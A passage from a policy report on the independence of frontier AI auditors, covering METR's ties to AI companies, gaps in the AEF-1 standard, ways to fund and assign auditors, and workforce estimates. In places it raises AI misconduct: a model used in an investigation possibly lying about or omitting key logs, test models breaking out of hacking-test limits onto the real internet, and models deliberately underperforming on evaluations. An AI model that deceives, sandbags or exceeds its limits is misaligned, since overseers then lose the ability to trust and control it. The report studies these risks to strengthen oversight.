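So the investigators had an AI model do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same family as the models in the attack, and used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI made the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The investigators admitted that they couldn't rule out that the model had lied or deliberately misled them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained that the field was using unproven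 and flawed tools to make up for far too little human time.

The investigators could have checked a random sample of the model's summaries by hand. This would catch ordinary mistakes, but it wouldn't reliably catch a model that described 995 messages accurately and left out the five that mattered. A model from another developer would have been less likely to protect OpenAI's models, but OpenAI would be reluctant to send its internal logs to a rival. The investigators could instead have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. It would probably have been less capable, but a second model from a different developer seems well worth using, even if it only flagged places where the two disagreed.

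Not counting anyone's wages, credits worth $400,000 fall within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire audit at the lowest assurance level. An evaluator paying list prices would need much more money or have to read much less. The company under investigation can therefore limit the inquiry by deciding how many free credits to give. OpenAI seems to have been generous this time, but a company that wanted a shallow inquiry could offer only $40,000.

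When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation. The manufacturer helps because it knows the aircraft best, but the government pays the investigators, and the law gives them the right to see the wreckage. OpenAI, by contrast, invited METR in voluntarily and could have decided not to.

### How close is METR to the companies it checks?

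Personal and professional ties, like money, can make an assessor lenient. Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the inquiry had ended.

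That is a good answer about the inquiry, but it doesn't cover the work METR has since agreed to do at OpenAI, where the same investigator would have an obvious conflict of interest. METR could deal with that by keeping the investigator off all OpenAI projects and saying so publicly.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the fullest case against METR and concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules accountants follow, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

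The essay also examines METR's funding. METR accepts free tokens, which are worth a lot of money because they are the main thing AI companies sell. Coefficient Giving, the largest grant-maker in AI safety, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient, but METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

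Gyges also objects that METR is far smaller than Anthropic and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

AI companies and safety officials defend these ties by saying that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are good at evaluating its models. This is true and explains why the ties exist, but they can still do harm. Enron's auditors also had relevant expertise, and some of them went on to work for Enron.

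METR's published work is better evidence in its favour, because it includes two reviews that an assessor whose main aim was to please its friends wouldn't have written. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and badly designed staff survey. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded.

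But a few critical reports don't settle whether an auditor is independent. In Gujarat, nobody could tell how badly the auditors were cheating until someone else measured the same chimneys. METR's record suggests it is scrupulously honest about Anthropic, but its staff may still unconsciously give people they know and like the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous, as the hidden evidence on research speed was.

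### Rules on conflicts of interest

Evaluators have tried to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Transluce will use the standard to document how it did its work at OpenAI.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), researcher and blogger Joe Bak-Coleman objects that the same names recur across the forum's members. For example, a METR board member and former chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

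In a second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through the gaps in AEF-1 itself:

- Its employment check misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it, or have a job offer from it.
- Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
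- An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It can't stop a company from using future access as a reward.

A few hours of drafting could fix the first four gaps, and accounting rules offer models for most of them. The gap on job offers matters because evaluators on a charity's salary might earn several times as much at the company they assess. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking certain senior financial jobs at a client. OpenAI's pilots already include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

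The last gap is the hardest to close. Without threatening anyone, a company can invite a different evaluator next time, or none at all. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute is a government body that doesn't depend on Anthropic for funding, but it still couldn't get access.

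### Evaluators can cause accidents too

Giving outsiders more access also creates more places where something can go wrong. Evaluators often test models with the safeguards off to find out the worst they can do. In the summer of 2026, models went beyond the limits of hacking tests at two outside organisations and reached the real internet. One was the UK's AI Security Institute, among the most experienced evaluators in the world. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the cases involving its own models and promised to review how it agrees on such tests with its partners.

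Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. It believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information, but it counted both incidents as near misses and now spends more on security.

These incidents give companies a legitimate reason to be careful about whom they let in, but also an excuse to keep assessors out. A developer that doesn't want an assessor to see its logs can always cite security, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the concern is sincere. An agreed security standard for assessors would help with both problems, because a company could no longer cite security to turn away an assessor that met the standard. It would also favour large firms, since a charity with 35 staff can't easily protect itself against a government's hackers.

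When assessors work on the company's premises and computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, confidential information stays at the company, but the company could monitor what they read.

### Who should choose and pay?

No single change deals with every way a company can influence its assessor.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Cutting the pay of a strict assessor | Choose a lenient one, or restrict access |
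| Assignment by a regulator | Choosing a lenient assessor | Restrict access or redact the report |
| Rotation | Friendships that build up over years | Choose a lenient successor |
| Conflict rules | Shares, side jobs and quick moves to the client | Favour assessors who don't cause trouble |
| Back-checks | Reports that don't match the evidence | Hide evidence from both teams |

Pooled fees are the easiest to arrange. The board that inspects auditors of American listed companies already gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on those companies, and larger ones pay more. Under a levy of 0.02% of revenue, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would pay $100,000 a year, and one with $50 billion would pay $10 million. The pool should also buy computing credits, so that the depth of an inquiry like METR's doesn't depend on how many credits the developer chooses to give. Donations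 fund some of this work today, but donors can lose interest, and some own shares in AI companies.

Assigning auditors would do more, judging by Gujarat, but the companies would resist it. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage bonds. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain bonds. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never set up the board.

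Assigning auditors to frontier AI companies would also be difficult because there are few assessors. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and only a few other organisations could replace it at either. A regulator choosing at random from a list of four would often pick an assessor with friends at the company. The regulator could still refuse assignments with the worst conflicts of interest, and California's designated organisations might eventually lengthen the list.

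Rotating auditors is the least promising remedy for now. American law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step down after five years but allows the firm to stay. An embedded evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, so replacing the whole team every year would lose much of the benefit of embedding. Once there are enough evaluators, rotating one or two at a time would be a sensible compromise.

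A bank could impose some of this on the refund agent's seller without any law. It could pick the assessor from a list, make the seller pay the fee into an account the bank controls, and have another firm repeat one test in ten. A group of banks could do this more cheaply, much as the card companies approve assessors for all their merchants.

A frontier developer has no customer with that much power over it, so the rules will probably have to come from a government. In Illinois, where the developer will choose the auditor and redact the report, the most useful amendment would be a short one that lets a state official read the full report and send a second team to check part of it against the company's records. Anthropic and OpenAI could also start now by each letting two of their current assessors check each other's work, since both assessors would already have access.

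## Are there enough qualified people?

A regulator can replace a lenient auditor, or send a second team to check the first, only if other qualified auditors are available. Few organisations can test frontier models today, and METR, one of the best known, has about 35 employees. Californian trade groups have already cited the shortage of auditors to argue against requiring audits. Employers faced a similar shortage in the early years of computer security and filled the jobs with people who had no qualifications in the subject, because none existed.

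### Security had jobs before it had exams

Harold Tipton became the first director of computer security at the manufacturer Rockwell International around 1979, judging by the career dates in iTnews' *Hal Tipton, Father of CISSP, dies at 89*. Ten years later he co-founded the organisation that runs the field's best-known exam. Most of his contemporaries had also come from other computing jobs and learned security on the job.

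By the mid-1980s employers wanted a way to tell which of these people were any good. In November 1988 a group of data processing managers brought several organisations together to design a certificate that didn't depend on any one company's products, according to the reference site Akarinohon. The idea predated the Morris worm, which struck that same month. The organisations set up ISC2, a non-profit, in 1989. In 1992 it finished an outline of what a practitioner should know, and in 1994 it launched its exam, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) (ISC2, 2024). ISC2's guide to the certificate (2024) dates its accreditation to about 2004, a decade later.

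*ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional*, a fact sheet from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the CISSP as a mid-level credential, not a first route into the profession. Beginners had to enter by other routes. The National Security Agency began endorsing university courses in security, and a British body called CREST began certifying penetration testers. Software companies started paying "bug bounties" to outsiders who reported flaws, so a self-taught hacker could earn money and a reputation without a degree or an employer.

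Information security certificates eventually became very popular. Akarinohon counts 156,054 CISSP holders as of July 2022. ISACA reports in *CISM has been earned by more than 100,000 information security professionals* that its certificate for security managers passed 100,000 recipients in a little over twenty years.

So the credentials came after the first jobs but before most of the demand. Privacy work followed a similar path, and the law's role is easier to see there. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) dates from 2000. In an undated essay, the IAPP says the field was already growing swiftly when regulators began requiring organisations to name a qualified person responsible for compliance. It says nothing had prepared the field for the surge that followed. The most important of these laws was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in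 2018. Around that time, the IAPP announced it had reached 25,000 certifications, twice as many as in 2016. It now puts the total at 100,000.

The IAPP sells exams and would like lawmakers to recognise them, but its account fits the dates. It is also somewhat reassuring for legislators who worry that AI auditors don't exist yet. Europe didn't have enough privacy officers when it began requiring them, and companies spent years catching up, but the requirement made people train. California has started with a registry for AI auditors and no duty to hire them, so it lacks the hiring requirement that got people to train in privacy.

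### What a "workforce gap" measures

Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, lists four estimates of unfilled security jobs worldwide, ranging from 2.8 million to 4.8 million, and concludes that nobody knows the right number.

ISC2 used to publish the most famous estimate of the shortage of security staff. It asked practitioners how many security staff their organisations needed and subtracted the number already working. IT Pro's *Global cyber security skills gap widens to three million* reported that one early figure, almost three million, came from a survey of fewer than 1,500 people.

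Suppose a bank's head of security has six staff, the most the budget allows, but thinks ten would be about right. The bank adds four people to the workforce gap, but it has no openings for graduates who train to fill it.

In the 2024 survey, the number of security workers that respondents said they needed rose while the workforce barely grew. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic* puts the global workforce at 5.5 million, up only 0.1% after growing 8.7% the year before. The number needed rose from 9.5 million to 10.2 million, so the gap between that number and the workforce widened by 19%. The article also cites LinkedIn data showing that new job postings had been falling in many countries, including the United States, Singapore and France.

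ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), based on answers from 16,029 people, explains that respondents now worry more about a lack of skills than a lack of staff. Of the respondents, 39% reported hiring freezes and 24% layoffs on security teams. A third said their organisations lacked the budget to staff those teams properly. Helen Patton, who used to lead security at Cisco, told the SANS Institute, a training company, that "we don't actually have a talent shortage in cybersecurity". That is a slight overstatement, since 30% of ISC2's respondents blamed their skills problem on not finding the right people, but many employers want more security staff than they are willing to pay for.

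Forecasts for AI deserve the same suspicion. The IAPP's essay, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, predicts that employers will need "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals "in short order". It doesn't explain where the number comes from or distinguish between people who would assess a company's AI from outside and those who would manage it inside the company.

### AI already has certificates

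Professional exams have come early in AI. The IAPP started training people for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) in 2023 and launched the exam in 2024, according to Global Security Mag's *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification*. Fewer than 4,000 people hold the certificate, according to a second-hand figure that AlgeriaTech News attributes to a 2025 IAPP report. That is a decent start for a new exam, but only about a fortieth of the number of people who held the CISSP, an information security certification, in 2022.

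ISACA, which certifies IT auditors and security managers, has a certificate in AI audit. ISACA says it is open only to people who already have a qualification in IT audit, internal audit or accounting. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) lists two more ISACA certificates, in AI security management and AI risk, and reports that a fourth, in governance, is due in early 2027. AI changes the work so quickly that ISACA has had to update its certificates more often, according to *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current* (Shepherd, 2026), a report from its October conference in Munich. ISC2 began developing an AI security certificate in July (ISC2, 2026).

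The organisations that offer these certificates earn money from exams and training, so launching new ones doesn't prove that employers want them. ISACA's strategy chief told reporters that uptake had been positive, but that is too vague to show how much demand there is. In ISACA's 2025 poll of more than 3,000 professionals, 32% said their organisations gave employees no AI training.

On 30 September 2026, the IAPP published a framework setting out who AI governance professionals are and what they should know, more than two years after it launched an exam for them. Casovan, in *AI Governance Skills Framework*, introduces it by asking what kinds of work these people do and whether every organisation needs such a person. ISC2 worked in the opposite order, writing down what experienced people already did before testing others on it.

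### The British plan

Britain is trying to organise the profession centrally. In June 2026 the government announced a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. The core members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. BCS lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

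- a voluntary code of ethics, probably with a public register of people who follow it
- a framework of the skills that different kinds of assessor need
- a list of the information assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the skills framework work abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should grow

A certificate comes later, and techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialism to get one. DSIT considered setting up a regulated profession immediately but thought that might be premature. That seems right, because giving certificate holders a legal monopoly would do harm if the certificate tested the wrong things.

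If the consortium keeps to its timetable, the skills framework will appear around the middle of 2027, and few people will have trained under it when Illinois's audit duty begins about six months later. ISC2 held its first exam five years after it was founded. At that pace, British AI auditors would sit their first exam in 2031.

### Auditing governance and testing a model

DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute studied what AI auditors need to know. All of them need to understand risks, law, ethics and the industry they work in. People who audit governance also need leadership and strategy skills, while those who assess the technology need much deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

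The jobs differ more than that list suggests. An experienced SOC 2 auditor could learn enough about AI in a few months to check the refund agent's £500 rule. AlgeriaTech News recommends eight weeks of study for a privacy professional who wants the AIGP certification.

Now suppose the same auditor has to find out whether an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack. The auditor has to design hard tasks, draw out the model's full ability, notice when it has cheated, and judge whether a poor result reflects a lack of ability or deliberate underperformance. Learning to do this usually takes years of working with language models, and no exam certifies these skills. A machine learning researcher with all of them but no audit or accounting qualification wouldn't be eligible for ISACA's AI audit exam.

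A good team for a frontier developer needs both researchers and auditors, because a researcher might not think to ask who approved an exception to the monitoring policy, and an auditor might accept a worthless test result. None of the British consortium's core members specialises in testing frontier models, so its framework could easily be much stronger on governance than on testing. One remedy would be a practical exam that gives candidates a week to find a hidden fault in a model.

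AI companies compete with evaluators for the same technical people and can usually pay them far more than a charity can. Evaluators can offer other things, such as the freedom to publish and the chance to see inside several companies. But smaller assurance firms have already told DSIT that they struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. A frontier evaluator that lost two of its ten best researchers would lose a good part of the expertise it sells.

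AI evaluators don't seem to have power over their clients, even though they are scarce. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

### How many people would it take?

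The frontier market is small. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. If there are ten frontier developers and each has a permanent team of six to twenty, the market needs roughly 60 to 200 people.

Audits that last only part of the year need fewer people, because one team can audit several companies. The number of people needed is the number of developers times the team size times the weeks each audit takes per year, divided by the weeks a person works per year, which the table assumes is 44.

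| Work at each of ten developers | Teams of 6 | Teams of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week audit a year | 8 people | 27 people |
| One twelve-week audit a year | 16 | 55 |
| Two twelve-week audits a year | 33 | 109 |
| A permanent team | 60 | 200 |

The smaller numbers are optimistic because they depend on audits being spread evenly over the year. If all ten developers wanted a twelve-week audit in the same quarter, the audits would require 60 to 200 people, as many as permanent teams would. This could happen because Illinois's duty begins on the same day for everyone, and the six companies in the White House accord have promised to engage an auditor by the end of December.

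Even the top of the range amounts to fewer than six organisations the size of METR. Lost Coast Outpost reports that in September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Many of them would never want to work as assessors, but the number of signatures suggests that enough people with the right interests exist.

Money shouldn't be the main obstacle either. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, 200 people would cost $100 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to invest at least twice that a year on average. Experience is the harder problem, since a new firm can hire twenty clever researchers in a few months but can't hire anyone who has led ten audits of frontier developers.

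For deployers, the assumption here is that 30,000 organisations need some outside check on their AI, which is about a third of the number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2024.

| Work at each of 30,000 organisations | Person-weeks a year | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person for two weeks, every three years | 0.67 | about 450 |
| One person for two weeks, every year | 2 | about 1,400 |
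| Two people for four weeks, every year | 8 | about 5,500 |
| The same, plus a one-week test by one person every quarter | 12 | about 8,200 |

The number of people needed varies eighteenfold, depending only on how many assessors visit, how long they stay and how often they come. It would also rise if a bank had five AI systems that each needed an audit. It would fall a long way if customers shared reports, and SOC 2 reports spread because they allow this. If the 30,000 organisations bought their AI from 3,000 sellers, and each seller had one thorough audit that all its customers could read, even the most demanding schedule would occupy only about 820 people.

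A workforce of several thousand needs common training, an ethics code and a way to remove incompetent members, so this side of the market would need a real profession. It could find 5,500 people by retraining about 3.5% of those who held a CISSP in 2022, or fewer if many recruits came from accounting and IT audit, as ISACA assumes in its entry rules. They would still have to want to change jobs, but people do that quickly when work is available.

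All of these figures are far below the IAPP's forecast of hundreds of thousands. That forecast could still come true if it mostly counts people inside companies who write policies, monitor the systems and prepare evidence for assessors. Ten such people at each of the 30,000 organisations would make 300,000. Most security workers also work for the organisations they protect. A forecast of AI assurance jobs that includes such staff will be very large, but it won't show how many of them will be auditors.

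### Will AI do the auditing?

ISACA expects AI to take over most of the technical work in its members' fields, according to Maundrill. People would focus on governance, configuring and monitoring the AI, and making final decisions. Much of an audit looks easy to automate. Software can compare every departed employee's last day with the date their account was closed, while a human auditor would check a sample of ten. It can also generate and run thousands of attacks on an AI refund agent overnight.

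Suppose an audit takes eight person-weeks: six for reading records, running tests and drafting, and two for interviews and judgement. If AI does 90% of the first part, the audit takes 2.6 person-weeks, and the number of assessors needed falls from the 5,500 in the table to about 1,800.

Whether the profession shrinks depends on how much the number of audits grows. If each audit needs about a third of the labour, the number of audits would have to slightly more than triple to employ as many people as before. That could happen among deployers. A small company that can't afford a $40,000 audit might buy one for $12,000, and a bank might have its agent tested every month instead of every quarter. But the law requires Illinois's developers to have only one audit a year, however cheap it gets, so automation there would either lower the fee or make the audit more thorough.

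The frontier teams probably won't shrink much. They have far more evidence than they can read, and the Hugging Face inquiry showed that someone still has to check the AI that reads it for them. AI should let a team of ten examine much more of a company, which is a better use of it than cutting the team to three.

Automation may do more damage at the entry level of the profession. Junior auditors learn by doing dull work, such as comparing lists of departed staff and chasing missing approvals, and after a few years they can tell when a record looks wrong. If AI does all of this work, firms may stop hiring juniors and find in 2035 that nobody can replace the seniors. ISC2 was already complaining in 2024 that security had too few entry points. Ross thinks AI might ease the staff shortage, and was writing about entry-level jobs in particular.

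The most likely result among deployers is a profession of thousands, each responsible for many more audits than an accountant could handle today. Employing tens of thousands of assessors would require far more audits than any current law or purchasing rule would create, and most of the extra money would probably go to the makers of the testing software.

### Signs that the pipeline works

The number of certificate holders will be the easiest figure to find and one of the least useful, because many people will take the exam to improve a CV. It would be better to count job adverts in which employers ask for an AI audit qualification and state a salary. Such an advert means the employer has a budget for the job, which the workforce gap never showed.

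Firms should also be hiring beginners. The field can train its own audit leaders if a graduate who joins an assurance firm in 2027 is leading audits by 2031. But if every new team leader comes from METR, an AI company or a government institute, experienced people are only moving between employers.

Evaluators could publish how many technical staff they lose each year and how many of them go to AI companies. Losing one in ten is normal turnover, but losing one in three would mean that charities and assurance firms were training people for the companies they assess. The figures would also show whether evaluators needed to pay more.

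The best evidence on whether there are enough qualified people to audit frontier developers should come from Illinois's first reports, because the law requires each one to list the people who worked on the audit. Unless the developers redact the names, a journalist could compare the lists in an afternoon. If the same thirty people did ten of the audits, a developer that falls out with its auditor will have almost no one else to hire.
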